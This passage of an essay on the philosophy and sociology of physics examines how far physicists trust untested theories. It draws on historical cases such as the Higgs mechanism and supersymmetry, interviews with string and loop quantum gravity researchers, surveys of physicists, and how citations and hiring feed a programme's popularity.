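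Kragh notes that these physicists called the theory "promising" or "suggestive" more often than "correct", so much of their commitment was to pursuing the theory rather than to its truth. But some went further. In 1881 Kelvin's only defence of the theory was that no other theory of matter was possible, which is the no-alternatives argument in its simplest form. In 1897 Thomson's work on the electron opened the way to another theory of matter. The vortex theory also produced an unusual amount of new mathematics, since Tait's attempt to classify knotted vortices helped to found modern knot theory. Although it was wrong, it led to this mathematics, which supports Dawid's doubt that new mathematics is a sign of truth.

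### Atoms before Perrin

The more general idea that matter consists of atoms turned out to be right, but it took a century to establish. *Scientific Realism and Classical Physics* (2008) notes that the chemists who used John Dalton's 1808 theory did not necessarily believe it.

Physicists had further evidence from the kinetic theory of gases, which explains pressure and temperature by the motion of molecules. But one of its predictions failed. Warming a gas takes more heat at constant pressure than at constant volume, and for gases with two atoms in each molecule the theory put the ratio of the two amounts at 1.33, while experiments gave 1.41. Physicists resolved the discrepancy only later, with quantum theory. Ernst Mach and the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald were still attacking the kinetic theory around 1900.

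In 1905 Einstein worked out how to test it with Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid. If molecules cause the jiggling by striking the particles, then the average squared distance that a particle moves in one direction during a time t is

⟨x²⟩ = RTt / (3πηaN)

Here R is the gas constant, T the temperature, η the liquid's viscosity, a the particle's radius and N Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of any substance. An experimenter can measure everything except N, and so can calculate N from the motion of the particles.

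Jean Perrin and his group began such experiments in 1908, using particles of uniform size. *Viscosity from Newton to Modern Non-equilibrium Statistical Mechanics* gives his early value of N as 6.7 × 10²³ and his overall range as 6.0 to 7.5 × 10²³. The modern value is 6.02 × 10²³. Ostwald conceded in a new edition of his chemistry textbook that there was now experimental evidence for atoms (*Albert Einstein*). Perrin wrote that the opponents' doubts had long been "legitimate and undeniably useful".

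People who believed in atoms before the decisive test were thus right, but they already had a good deal of data from chemistry and gases. Even after 1905, trust in the theory was shallow. When another researcher's early experiment seemed to contradict Einstein's formula, Perrin was shocked at how quickly French physicists accepted that the theory was wrong. *Brownian Motion, "Diverse and Undulating"* (2007) quotes his conclusion that people give theories only limited credit.

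### The Higgs mechanism

Dawid's favourite example is the Higgs boson, which physicists believed in for decades before they found it. The Standard Model depends on gauge symmetry, which means that its equations keep their form when certain quantities change independently at every point in space and time. This symmetry helps keep the theory's predictions finite. But adding a mass for particles such as the electron directly to the equations breaks the symmetry, and without masses the theory contradicts observation.

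In 1964 several physicists, including Peter Higgs, proposed a field that is not zero even in its lowest-energy state, so it has a value everywhere in space. Particles gain mass by interacting with the field, and the equations keep their symmetry. The proposal also predicted a new particle. Physicists found one in 2012 at the Large Hadron Collider, which governments had paid billions to build partly for this search.

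In an interview published by Stockholm University, *To trust or not to trust theories in contemporary cosmology*, Dawid says that physicists had been quite sure since the 1980s that a Higgs boson "of some kind" existed. The Standard Model could not explain particle masses without it, and no other satisfactory explanation was in sight. This kind of reasoning also had a track record, because the Standard Model had begun as the only available solution to a technical problem. Although Dawid accepts that the Higgs mechanism was an essential part of the Standard Model, he counts the case as non-empirical because the mechanism made its own predictions, including a new particle, which scientists could assess separately.

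Woit finds the Higgs example hard to take seriously. In *String Theory and Post-Empiricism* (2014), he replies that experimenters had tested the Standard Model exhaustively before 2012, and that its success was a huge amount of indirect evidence for the Higgs. The alternatives, including supersymmetry and technicolor, in which a new force replaces the Higgs field, were more complicated and had no evidence behind them. He says that using the case to support a theory with no experimental evidence is "something completely different".

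The philosopher William Wolf (2023) explains in *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* why the inference was so strong. He points out that many of the Standard Model's earlier successes depended on the Higgs mechanism, because without it the model describes massless particles. Evidence for the model was therefore evidence for the mechanism. He finds the same pattern in two predictions of general relativity. One is that the universe must expand or contract, since Arthur Eddington showed in 1930 that Einstein's static universe was unstable. The other is gravitational waves, whose existence Einstein at times doubted and which detectors first picked up directly a century after he published the theory. In each case a tested theory required the untested claim. Wolf thinks the case for cosmic inflation is weaker because it rests mainly on what inflation would explain.

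The Higgs case shows that physicists can correctly infer a new particle decades before they can produce it, though Woit is right that string theory has nothing comparable to the evidence for the Standard Model. Calculations from the 1970s showed that without a Higgs boson, or something that did the same job, the Standard Model would give probabilities greater than one for collisions between certain particles at around a trillion electronvolts. The collider was therefore almost bound to find something, but physicists were less certain about its form, and it would not necessarily be the single particle of the simplest version. *Philosophical perspectives on ad hoc hypotheses and the Higgs mechanism* (2013) argues that this version was ad hoc, in the philosophers' sense, until the discovery provided independent evidence for it.

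### Proton decay and supersymmetry

Other theories built on the Standard Model did less well. SU(5), the simplest grand unified theory, unified three forces but failed because it predicted that protons decay faster than experiments allow. Part of its appeal was that it explained why the electric charges of the proton and the electron cancel exactly, though it was not designed to.

SU(5) predicted that a proton lasts at most about 10³¹ years on average. The universe is only about 10¹⁰ years old, but a thousand tonnes of water contains roughly 3 × 10³² protons, so dozens should decay in it each year. Physicists put large tanks of water underground and watched for decays. By the mid-1980s, about ten years after Georgi and Glashow proposed the simplest version, the absence of decays had ruled it out. The lower limit on the proton's lifetime for the decay it favoured is now above 10³⁴ years. Some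 more complicated grand unified theories, which allow longer lifetimes, have not been ruled out.

Supersymmetry gives every known particle a heavier partner. Many theorists expected the Large Hadron Collider to find some of these partners because of naturalness, the principle that a theory should not depend on huge quantities cancelling almost perfectly. The main example is the mass of the Higgs particle. Quantum effects add an amount to the square of this mass that grows with the square of the highest energy at which the Standard Model holds. If that energy is ten trillion electronvolts, the added amount is several hundred times the measured squared mass. If it is the Planck energy, the added amount is more than 10³² times too large, and some other term must cancel it to more than thirty digits. Supersymmetric partners would cancel it automatically, but only if they were not much heavier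 than about a trillion electronvolts.

The theory seemed to have other advantages. With the partners included, the strengths of three forces converge at a single high energy, and the lightest partner could be dark matter. Dawid counts unexpected explanations like these as support. Searches at the collider now reach well past a trillion electronvolts and have found no partners. In common models, they exclude partners of the gluon, the carrier of the strong force, up to about two trillion. Heavier partners could still exist, but the heavier they are, the less they help with naturalness, which was the reason for expecting them at the collider.

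Defenders of naturalness point to its past successes. In 1974, for example, Mary Gaillard and Benjamin Lee used related reasoning to estimate the mass of the charm quark before anyone had discovered it. *What Naturalness Measures* (2026) accepts this track record but argues that it supports only a kind of naturalness that already had an independent justification, not the wider use that theorists made of the principle.

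| Theory | What trust rested on | How strong it was | What the test showed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vortex atom | Elegant mathematics, nothing to adjust | Wide interest in Britain, firm belief among a few | No decisive test; supporters gave up | About 30 years |
| Atoms | Chemistry and the behaviour of gases | Widespread use, divided belief | Brownian motion matched the prediction | 100 years |
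| Higgs mechanism | A heavily tested theory needed it | Near certainty that some form existed | The particle exists | 48 years |
| Simplest grand unified theory | Unity, simplicity, an explanation of electric charge | High, with no equally attractive rival | Protons do not decay at the predicted rate | About 10 years |
| Supersymmetry at collider energies | Naturalness, converging forces, dark matter | Many theorists expected it | No partners so far | About 30 years |

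### What a handful of cases can show

The two successes had strong support from data before the decisive test. The Higgs mechanism also resolved a contradiction in a theory that worked, whereas the Standard Model fits experiments well without grand unification or supersymmetry. This suggests that an untested idea deserves more trust when a tested theory fails without it. String theory only partly meets this standard, because general relativity and quantum theory need reconciling but nobody has shown that only strings can do it. The pattern rests on very few cases, though, and is easy to find once the results are known.

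The answer depends heavily on which cases count. SU(5) failed, and it seems to belong in Dawid's reference class, the past theories he compares string theory with. A defender could exclude it because other grand unified theories appeared at about the same time. But the same reasoning would exclude the Higgs mechanism, which also had rivals, such as Woit's examples of technicolor and supersymmetry. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) raises a similar difficulty about general relativity, which presumably belongs to the record. Einstein checked his equations against Mercury's orbit while he was still developing them, and rival theories were in circulation, so physicists did not first trust the theory for lack of alternatives.

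Successes are also easier to remember than failures. Kragh (2017), in *Fundamental Theories and Epistemic Shifts*, discusses the principle of plenitude, the idea that whatever the laws of physics allow must exist. Its famous successes run from the positron to the Higgs boson, but Kragh says there is a failure for every success, and that the successes are better known because "history is written by the victors". Eddington claimed to calculate the constants of nature by pure reasoning and blamed the measurements when they disagreed with his values, but few people now study his theory.

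This bias can be large. Suppose that only 20 per cent of trusted theories turn out to be right, and that historians remember 90 per cent of the successes but 20 per cent of the failures. Then 53 per cent of the remembered theories would be successes. Failures are also harder to date. Physicists announced the discovery of the Higgs boson at a press conference on a known day, but supersymmetry can be adjusted to predict particles at higher energies, and interest in the vortex atom faded gradually.

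Five theories would be too few to show much even if the sample were unbiased. If the vortex atom counts as a failure, two of the five passed. If we assume that every trusted theory has the same chance of passing, and treat all values of that chance as equally likely before looking at the cases, there is a 90 per cent probability that the chance lies between about 15 and 73 per cent. That range is compatible with both Dawid's confidence and his critics' doubts.

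Philosophers have tried to learn from larger sets of cases. Kragh describes a 1988 project that compared sixteen historical episodes, from Copernicus to the electroweak theory, with general rules about how science develops. It produced interesting studies but no significant general method, and he says a different choice of episodes would have given a different result. The astrophysicist Thomas Gold argued in 1956 that analogies with past science are no better a guide to the future than earlier spins of a roulette wheel are to the next one.

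Kragh thinks Gold went too far. He doubts that knowing more history would make string theorists better at physics, but he thinks it can correct exaggerated claims that their situation is new. In a 1998 interview, Edward Witten, a leading string theorist, imagined the theory's final form dropping out of the sky. Kragh replaces "string" with "vortex" in the opening sentence, and the result reads like a Victorian hope for the vortex atom. He says the likeness is in method and rhetoric, not content. He concludes more firmly that fundamental theories have needed some connection with observation to succeed as physics, but adds that this pattern need not continue.

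Dawid writes that how far to rely on non-empirical confirmation depends on how reliable it has been. If one of its methods had succeeded every time for many generations, he says, refusing to trust it would be as irrational as refusing to step on a bridge. The cases here fall far short of that, though Dawid does not claim that non-empirical confirmation is that reliable in practice.

Dawid, Woit, Wolf and Kragh all chose their examples rather than drawing them at random. A fairer test would start with a list of theories compiled before the results were known. For recent decades, that list could come from hep-th, the theoretical high-energy physics section of arXiv, a server where physicists have posted papers since 1991. Researchers could pick papers from it at random, record how much their authors and readers trusted each theory, and track what happened to it. But most of the theories there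 have never been tested, and those that have may be unlike the rest.

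## What physicists say about their trust: interviews, surveys and recorded debates

Researchers can ask living physicists how far they trust an untested theory, whereas historians have to work it out from old papers and letters. For *Subjectifying objectivity* (2020), Thomas Krendl Gilbert, a doctoral student interested in the sociology of science, and Andrew Loveridge, a theoretical physicist, interviewed string theorists and loop quantum gravity researchers to find out what guides their field when it has almost no data.

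### Fifty interviews with string and loop theorists

The pair held about 50 interviews in the United States, Canada, Britain, France and Germany, with physicists ranging from new graduate students to emeritus professors. Interviews lasted 90 minutes on average, and up to three hours with a founder of one of the fields. They covered how each physicist had entered the subject, recent work in quantum gravity, the merits and faults of the rival camp, and the role of thought experiments.

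To draw out opinions, the interviewers brought up the 2013 "firewall" paper, which Polchinski co-wrote. It uses a thought experiment to argue that four widely accepted principles cannot all hold for a black hole. One comes from general relativity, two from quantum theory and particle physics, and one from Hawking's work on black hole entropy. A physicist's choice of which to drop or change shows which theory he or she trusts more. The interviewers noted when people stood up, looked pained or fell silent for ten seconds or longer, and interpreted these reactions as the strain of taking a controversial position.

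For the statistics, they selected 32 interviews that covered similar ground and represented all career stages. They read these sentence by sentence and marked every expression of preference, which they called a taste. They did not count "The black hole information paradox is unsolved", because it only states a fact. Both of them coded the first 12 interviews and agreed more than 90 per cent of the time. For the rest, one coded and the other checked.

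Each taste had two opposite poles, and a physicist's score depended on how often they favoured each. The score for the epistemic taste was (P − V)/(P + V), where P is the number of pragmatic remarks and V is the number of visionary ones. A physicist who made nine pragmatic remarks and three visionary ones would score 0.5.

| Taste | Poles | String theorists | Loop researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Particle physics or general relativity | Spread over the whole range | Almost all general relativity |
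| Epistemic | Pragmatic (useful, quick, quantitative) or visionary (truth, concepts, history) | Mostly pragmatic | Mostly visionary, with some of every kind |
| Social | Working with others or working alone | Mostly with others | Mixed |
| Charisma | Drawn to prestigious institutions or to impressive individuals | Spread over the whole range | Mixed |

Epistemic taste, meaning ideas about how to do research, separated the camps better than physical taste did. Gilbert and Loveridge think it matters more than the usual division between particle physicists and relativists. One pragmatic interviewee said that even if "a little fairy" revealed that string theory was wrong, it had proved useful over and over again. This is a reason to keep working on the theory even if one is certain it is false.

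Eminent string theorists tended to be more pragmatic than their juniors, but their tastes in physics had little to do with their eminence. In loop quantum gravity, eminent researchers were more likely to favor quantum field theory, an unusual preference in that field. The interviewers had expected senior people to voice their tastes more freely, but found little or no sign of this.

Gilbert and Loveridge draw on the historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison, who showed that scientists' ideal of objectivity has changed over time. In one version, scientists are objective when they keep themselves out of the work. Gilbert and Loveridge argue that in quantum gravity objectivity belongs to the community, whose members decide together, by shared standards, what counts as a good result. They found this mostly in string theory. One researcher told them that right and wrong have "an internally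 decided meaning" there, such as whether the mathematics is consistent. The same researcher trusted colleagues to search thoroughly, saying that people pour into a new line of work and anyone who comes back a year later will find it "picked to the bone".

For the no-alternatives argument, though, this counts as a narrow search, because it stays inside string theory. Gilbert and Loveridge observe that the field welcomes many ways of working, as long as the work is on string theory. They suggest that this tolerance helped string theory to dominate.

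The study has weaknesses. Gilbert and Loveridge drew their categories from the same interviews they used to test them, and anyone reading a transcript about strings or loops would know the speaker's camp. Thirty-two people are also few for so many comparisons. Gilbert and Loveridge suspect that physicists form their tastes early and choose a camp to match, since several recalled having firm views on science when young. But they also report that people whose tastes did not fit their camp suffered setbacks or frustration. If such people tend to leave, those who remain will look well matched even if taste played no part in their original choice.

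### Agreement about the theory, disagreement about its promise

In a 2010 lecture, the string theorist Andrew Strominger gave string theory a report card, with an A for inspiring pure mathematics and a B for inspiring other areas of physics. He said that anyone who knew the subject would give roughly the same grades, but that people would disagree about whether the student had passed. He added that she was the only student in the class, so failing her would mean shutting the school. Woit and the string theorist Luboš Motl, bloggers on opposite sides of the debate over string theory, both accepted the grades. Woit objected only to the claim about shutting the school, because he thought a failed idea was a reason to try others.

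Sophie Ritson begins *Constraints and Divergent Assessments of Fertility in Non-Empirical Physics* with this exchange. She studied what physicists wrote and said during the controversy, and sorted their arguments by constraint, a requirement that any acceptable theory must meet. Constraints serve much of the purpose that experiments serve in other fields. Crowther (2025) likewise finds in *On the Motivations for Seeking a Theory of Quantum Gravity* that philosophical and theoretical concerns have driven the search more than data have.

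Four of Ritson's constraints had support on both sides. Everyone wants a consistent theory. John Schwarz, one of string theory's founders, thought in 1998 that string theory was the only consistent way to combine quantum mechanics with general relativity, and so "must almost certainly be correct". Rovelli thinks consistency is necessary but not sufficient. Richard Feynman, who had helped remove the infinities from the quantum theory of electromagnetism, also did not accept string theory's lack of infinities as proof that it was unique.

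Physicists also agree that a quantum theory of gravity should be background independent. In general relativity the equations determine the shape of space and time, whereas string theorists usually calculate with strings moving through a space whose shape they have fixed beforehand. Smolin called this string theory's chief weakness. Polchinski replied that the limitation lies in the mathematical language, not the physics, and that theorists often discover a theory before they find the right language for it. Rovelli wrote, "Let's not talk about hopes, let's talk about achievements." He would rather build background independence in from the start than hope to recover it later.

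String theorists also lack a complete formulation of their theory, and mostly work with approximations to exact equations that nobody knows. In 1997 Juan Maldacena proposed that string theory in one kind of curved space is equivalent to a quantum theory without gravity. If so, the quantum theory would define string theory exactly, at least in that space. Smolin wants a proof before he accepts the equivalence. Polchinski answered that physicists understand far more than they can prove.

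The fourth constraint is usefulness in other areas of physics. String methods have helped physicists study superconductors and the hot soup of quarks that colliders produce. The string theorist Clifford Johnson considers such work a way to learn what the theory can do, and calls the quest for a theory of everything naive. Rovelli accepts the applications but draws no conclusion about gravity from them, because he would expect so much effort to produce something useful. Physicists also disagree about the significance of Strominger and Vafa's calculation of black hole entropy. The string theorist Michael Duff took it as a sign that string theorists were on the right track. Critics pointed out that it dealt with an extreme, five-dimensional kind of black hole, and Rovelli noted that loop quantum gravity has had partial success with the same problem.

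Ritson describes these as disputes about fertility, meaning how much a theory has helped research and is likely to help it in future. The people who judged string theory the most promising approach, such as Strominger, Polchinski, Schwarz and Duff, had mostly worked on it. Those who disagreed, such as Woit, Rovelli and the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, mostly had not, though Smolin had. Ritson finds the pattern unsurprising, but it makes expert opinion hard to use as evidence. People who work on a theory know its strengths best, but they chose it because they expected it to succeed, and they have the most to lose if it fails.

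Ritson's findings also count against part of Dawid's account. He explains the dispute over string theory as a clash between physicists who trust only data and those who have adopted a new way of assessing theories. Ritson found that both sides applied the same constraints but disagreed about how well string theory met them. She adds that hardly any critics want research on string theory to stop, so defending the right to pursue it does not answer their objections.

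### How the multiverse split the string theorists

Two other constraints divided string theorists. For almost thirty years most of them assumed that the right theory would be unique. In 1985 they knew of only five consistent versions, and David Gross hoped that a unique theory would fix all the constants of nature and even the number of dimensions. The discovery of the landscape undermined that hope. In 2003 Leonard Susskind argued that physicists should abandon uniqueness and adopt anthropic reasoning, as Weinberg had done with the cosmological constant. Anthropic reasoning explains features of our universe by what observers need in order to exist. At a conference that year Gross quoted Churchill on never giving up.

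The dispute over anthropic reasoning peaked at Strings 2005, an annual string theory conference, held that year in Toronto. Polchinski told the audience that the next revolution in string theory had already happened, with the turn to anthropic reasoning. Strominger had no logical objection to anthropic reasoning but expected that "nothing interesting is going to come out of it". The moderator, Steve Shenker, asked whether the anthropic principle or fundamental physics would explain the cosmological constant by the year 3000. The panel of eight leading theorists split evenly. The audience voted against the anthropic principle, by about four to one according to one string theorist's estimate.

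This was a show of hands among people who had chosen to attend, and the only count comes from a comment on Woit's blog. Still, it suggests that most string theorists in the room rejected an idea that outsiders often treat as string theory's official position. Many of the objections were about whether the idea was worth pursuing rather than whether it was true. Motl thought anthropic reasoning would reduce physicists' curiosity, but a true explanation could do that too. Polchinski admitted that he had resisted anthropic reasoning long after he realised it was probably necessary.

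### Rival ideas of science, and rival Einsteins

When physicists argue about whether string theory is science, they are also arguing about jobs, money and authority. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn called this boundary work, in which scientists define science to include their own work and exclude their rivals'. Ritson and Camilleri apply the idea to string theory and point out that the case is unusual because the dominant group has had to defend its status. Woit praised their study on his blog for not taking sides.

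The Nobel laureate Sheldon Glashow compared string theory to medieval theology, and the cosmologist Lawrence Krauss compared it to intelligent design. Defenders answered with several definitions of science. Gabriele Veneziano, whose formula started string theory, held that the theory is falsifiable in principle but needs more development before anyone can test it. Edward Witten counted gravity as a prediction of string theory, although everyone already knew about it. Brian Greene, a string theorist and popular author, supported this by imagining a history in which string theory came first. Others measured progress by the number of problems solved.

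Woit conceded that much theoretical work is speculative, and that people pursuing a speculation are doing science if a large part of the scientific community finds it reasonable. He said string theory meets that standard. But the standard makes scientific status depend on scientists' opinion, so a theory's status as science cannot be evidence that the opinion is correct.

In *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics*, the historian Jeroen van Dongen argues that the underlying question in the string theory debate is who counts as a proper physicist, and that both sides appeal to Einstein to answer it. Einstein spent his last decades looking for a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism, with hardly any help from experiment. Robert Oppenheimer privately called him "completely cuckoo". Greene says Einstein was "simply ahead of his time" and that string theorists have taken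 up his dream. Polchinski admired the Einstein who finished general relativity, but cared less for his philosophical side. Smolin prefers the philosophical Einstein, who ignored powerful seniors and questioned first principles.

Einstein wrote in 1938 that the problem of gravitation had turned him into a believer in mathematical simplicity as the only reliable source of truth. He recommended relying on it to younger colleagues because, he said, it had led him to general relativity. Van Dongen thinks that Einstein's later recollections exaggerated the role of mathematics and played down the physical reasoning, though another historian, John Norton, disagrees. If van Dongen is right, Einstein's famous testimony in favour of trusting mathematics is inaccurate about how he worked. The method also failed him after general relativity. In 1933 he told an audience in Oxford that his simplest equations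 gave the key to the electron and the proton, but the result was spurious.

Van Dongen doubts that any rule for good method will settle the dispute, because each side learned its standards from its own practice. He half-jokingly suggests calling the new field "meta"-physics and funding it as generously as before.

### Marking off outsiders

Physicists seldom need to argue about what counts as science when amateurs send them theories of everything. In the 1990s the mathematical physicist John Baez wrote a humorous "crackpot index" that scores such authors on their habits. Some of string theory's defenders would also score points on it, both for claiming to have a revolutionary theory without making concrete testable predictions (50 points) and for suggesting that Einstein, in his later years, was groping towards their ideas (30 points).

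The difference between these physicists and amateurs is mostly social. They have physics training, university posts and colleagues who check their calculations. In *The Ecology of Fringe Science and its Bearing on Policy*, Harry Collins, Andrew Bartlett and Luis Reyes-Galindo (2016) looked at how arXiv polices what it accepts, and at the organisations and journals that unorthodox physicists have set up. They describe the mainstream as a community built on consensus and the fringe as one built on dissent, and they advise governments to rely on the mainstream. That is sound advice where the consensus rests on evidence. For an untestable theory, membership of the mainstream shows that competent people have checked the mathematics, but it is much weaker evidence that the theory describes the world.

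In September 2023, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter that applied the same label, pseudoscience, to a theory in neuroscience. Integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi developed, identifies consciousness with the degree to which a system's parts form a causally unified whole. Earlier that year, a group of laboratories had announced the first results of a large experiment that tested the theory's predictions against those of a rival, and press reports had described integrated information theory as a leading theory. The signatories argued that the experiment had tested only side claims, which other theories share, and not the theory's core. They also listed consequences they found absurd, for example that an inactive grid of logic gates could be conscious.

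The philosopher David Chalmers thinks integrated information theory has many problems, but he compared calling it "pseudoscience" to dropping a nuclear bomb on a regional dispute. In 2025 Tononi and his colleagues replied in Nature Neuroscience that the accusation was a sign of a crisis in the dominant approach, which explains consciousness by the computations a brain performs. Van Dongen similarly interprets the dispute over string theory as a clash of paradigms.

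The letter's best argument is about which parts of a theory a test supports, and it applies equally to inflation and the multiverse. The number of signatures adds little to that argument, because the signatories volunteered and nobody counted the researchers who read the letter and declined to sign.

### Is string theory's popularity sociological?

The best-known confrontation in the physicists' own quarrel took place in December 2015 at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, at the meeting Ellis and Silk had called for. Scientific American's *Is String Theory Science?* reported that it brought feuding physicists together with philosophers. Gross came as an ally of Dawid, whose book he had endorsed in a lecture to string theorists the year before. Gross had once held that physicists need philosophers as much as birds need ornithologists, but he now said that "we need each other". He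 and Rovelli clashed over whether string theory owes its popularity to sociology.

Other physicists had been arguing about this for a decade. Smolin attributes the concentration on string theory to groupthink and hiring practices. Polchinski called it a scientific judgement by theorists with very different tastes. Sean Carroll made the same case in *The String Theory Backlash* (2006), writing that many smart people consider the theory the most promising route to quantum gravity and would change their minds if something better came along. He pointed out that Michael Green and Schwarz had worked on it almost alone for years, until a single result in 1984 won over the field.

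A graduate student who commented under Carroll's post described a classmate who was swayed towards string theory partly because brilliant people were working on it and were convinced. "That many very smart people probably aren't all wrong," he reasoned. Another student was drawn to loop quantum gravity, which nobody at the university worked on, and seemed likely to leave.

The classmate's reason is both intellectual and sociological. It is sensible to treat expert opinion as evidence, but an opinion formed this way adds no independent judgement of the theory. If 10 physicists judged a theory on its merits and 90 others then followed them, 100 physicists would believe it on the basis of only 10 independent judgements. Carroll and Smolin could therefore both be right about the same people.

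Physicists' stated reasons also differ from what they do. Carroll says that quantum gravity is by far the best reason to work on string theory. Jacques Distler, a string theorist at the University of Texas, agreed, but wrote in the comments that departments also hire string theorists for other reasons, especially because their methods help colleagues in neighbouring fields. He said that employing so many of them would be hard to justify if string theory were only a theory of quantum gravity. So the number of string theory jobs overstates how many departments are counting on the theory being true.

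Career pressure is another motive that people rarely give for their own choices. In Edge's *Looking in the Wrong Places*, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder says that researchers on short contracts work on whatever they can finish quickly, so the ideas that survive are those that generate many papers, whether or not they help advance science.

String theorists predicted supersymmetry, but they did not all plan to give up the theory if it was absent. In 1998 Witten called supersymmetry a "genuine prediction" of string theory. The same year Schwarz wrote that he expected physicists to find it, but "I would not abandon this theory if supersymmetry turns out to be absent". Greene and others said that finding it would suggest that string theory was on the right track. Schwarz's position was honest and he stated it in advance, but it limits how much a discovery could have supported the theory. If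 someone thinks supersymmetry has an even chance of turning up, and its absence would lower their credence in string theory by two percentage points, then its discovery can raise that credence by only two points. If they expected a discovery to raise it by more, their credence should already have been higher.

Fear of colleagues may also keep doubts out of the record. At the Strings 2018 conference in Okinawa, the organisers invited participants to submit questions for a panel. Gross, who chaired it, said that the largest group of questions was about the connection between string theory and experiment. Most people had submitted theirs anonymously. One after another, the panellists said that the lack of a connection did not worry them, and nobody in the audience followed up. Van Dongen concludes that the field lacks a culture of open debate on matters of principle. People also send anonymous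 questions out of shyness or convenience, so the episode is only suggestive. Still, most of the doubt in the room appeared only in the submitted questions.

### What the surveys show

Anonymous surveys partly avoid this problem. *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (Chen, Halper and Afshordi, 2025) reports replies from 85 of the 151 registered participants at a 2024 conference on black holes, a response rate of 56 per cent. String theory was the most popular approach to quantum gravity, with 21 per cent, while the alternatives together had 19 per cent. Cosmic inflation was the most popular explanation of the early universe, but it also fell short of a majority, at 44 per cent.

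These figures are uncertain because 66 participants did not answer. About 18 respondents chose string theory. Its share of the whole conference could be from 12 per cent, if none of the 66 would have chosen it, to 56 per cent, if all of them would have.

In a later and much larger poll, *Big Mysteries Survey*, Afshordi, Halper and colleagues (2026) worked with the American Physical Society's *Physics Magazine* to collect 1,675 responses between 28 July and 9 September 2025. When asked which candidate was most likely to provide a theory of quantum gravity, respondents most often chose "no opinion".

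| View of quantum gravity | Share of 1,675 respondents |
|---|---|
| String theory | 18.9% |
| Gravity is not quantum | 17.7% |
| Loop quantum gravity | 12.7% |
| All listed non-string quantum approaches together | 23.1% |

Asked why the constants of nature permit life, 26 per cent said that the values are brute facts that need no explanation. A combined 28.8 per cent chose the multiverse or intelligent design. People who chose the multiverse were unusually likely to favour the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs in some branch of reality. Those who thought that information escapes from black holes in the radiation they emit were unusually likely to favour string theory. Answers to different questions thus seem to be linked, so agreement on several questions does not amount to several independent judgements.

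Anyone could fill in the questionnaire online, so there is no response rate. The society had invited science enthusiasts as well as researchers, according to Gizmodo's *One of the Largest Physics Surveys Ever Finds No One Agrees*. Niayesh Afshordi and colleagues warn against treating the results as a precise estimate of physicists' opinion, but Perimeter Institute, the Canadian research centre where Afshordi works, reported that 19 per cent "of physicists" favour string theory.

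The poll also measured only which candidate respondents thought likeliest, not how likely they thought it was. Someone who gave string theory a 10 per cent chance and every rival less would have chosen string theory. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that physicists in general regard string theory as established. Gilbert and Loveridge estimate that string theorists outnumber loop researchers by about ten to one, but in the poll string theory led loop quantum gravity by only three to two. Trust in string theory seems to be concentrated among the people who work on it.

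A 2025 survey by the journal Nature came closer to measuring credence. It asked about interpretations of quantum mechanics, most of which predict the same experimental results and so cannot be tested against one another. Nature emailed more than 15,000 researchers whose recent papers involved quantum mechanics and received just over 1,100 responses, roughly 7 per cent. The Copenhagen interpretation, the traditional textbook view, was the most popular, with 36 per cent. The Debrief, a science news site, reports 17 per cent for interpretations that treat the quantum state as information rather than a physical thing, 15 per cent for many worlds and 7 per cent for Bohmian mechanics, in which hidden waves guide the particles. Nature also asked respondents how confident they were, and only about a quarter thought their preferred interpretation was correct. Others regarded it as adequate or as a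 useful tool. The *Physics Magazine* poll found almost the same support for Copenhagen, 35.7 per cent, but only 11 per cent for many worlds.

The two surveys that Afshordi helped to run also asked about dark energy, which makes the universe's expansion accelerate. In 2024, 38 per cent attributed it to a cosmological constant and 16 per cent to a field that changes over time. New measurements of the distribution of galaxies then suggested that dark energy may be changing, and the shares in 2025 were 24.0 per cent for the constant and 25.9 per cent for the changing field. Over the same period, support for string theory went from 21 to 18.9 per cent, well within the uncertainty of the smaller survey. Part of the shift on dark energy may reflect the different people who answered, since support for modifying gravity to explain away dark matter also rose, from 1 to 11.5 per cent. But the results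 also fit what one would expect if physicists change their minds when data arrive, since there were no new data on quantum gravity.

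## Counts of papers, citations and jobs, before and since AI

Counts of papers, citations and jobs record what physicists do rather than what they say, but they have their own distortion. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton, drawing on interviews with Nobel laureates, argued that famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work, for example when both make the same discovery or sign the same paper. He called this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew that begins "unto every one that hath shall be given".

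### How a programme can feed on its own popularity

The same thing can happen to whole research programmes. A department hires someone from a popular programme, partly because it is popular. The new professor trains students, who cite the professor and other members of the programme. Those citations help the students find posts and help justify the next appointment. This loop can run for decades unless a decisive experiment breaks it, as the search for proton decay did for the simplest grand unified theory.

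In a simple model, chance alone can give one programme most of the posts. Suppose two equally good programmes start with one professor each, and each new post goes to a programme with a probability equal to its current share of the posts. In the long run, a programme's share is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100 per cent, so there is a one in five chance that one of the two ends up with more than 90 per cent. If one starts with two professors and the other with one, the larger ends up with the majority three times out of four.

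Citations can make the feedback stronger. If physicists cited only their own programme, the average physicist would collect as many citations in a small programme as in a large one, but the leading physicists would collect more in the large one. A paper that everyone in the programme cites gets ten times as many citations in a programme ten times the size, and leading departments hire from among the leading physicists. If a programme's chance of filling each post grew with the square of its size, one of two equally good programmes would eventually fill every new post.

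The best-known count of jobs comes from Lee Smolin's 2006 book against string theory. He counted 22 tenured particle theorists in six leading American physics departments who had earned their doctorates after 1981. Twenty of them had made their reputations in string theory or related approaches. Eight of the nine particle physicists who had won MacArthur fellowships, a prestigious American award, were string theorists.

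The concentration is striking, but "related approaches" is a loose category, and the figures cover a few elite departments at one time. Showing that hiring committees favoured string theorists would also require knowing how many of the strong applicants were string theorists. As Distler pointed out, departments also hire string theorists for methods that help their colleagues.

A programme may be popular because it is better. In the model, a programme with no advantage ends up with more than 90 per cent of the posts one time in ten. If a better programme did so half the time, such dominance would multiply by five the odds that the programme was better. That is useful but not overwhelming evidence, and "better" could mean more useful or easier to work on rather than true. The model also cannot explain how string theory first became popular, since Green and Schwarz had few colleagues to cite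 them before their 1984 result.

Citation counts are ambiguous in the same way. Maldacena's 1997 paper is among the most cited in physics, but many of those who cite it use his equivalence to study other quantum theories, and would have just as much reason to cite it if nature contained no strings.

### Five hundred papers about a fluctuation

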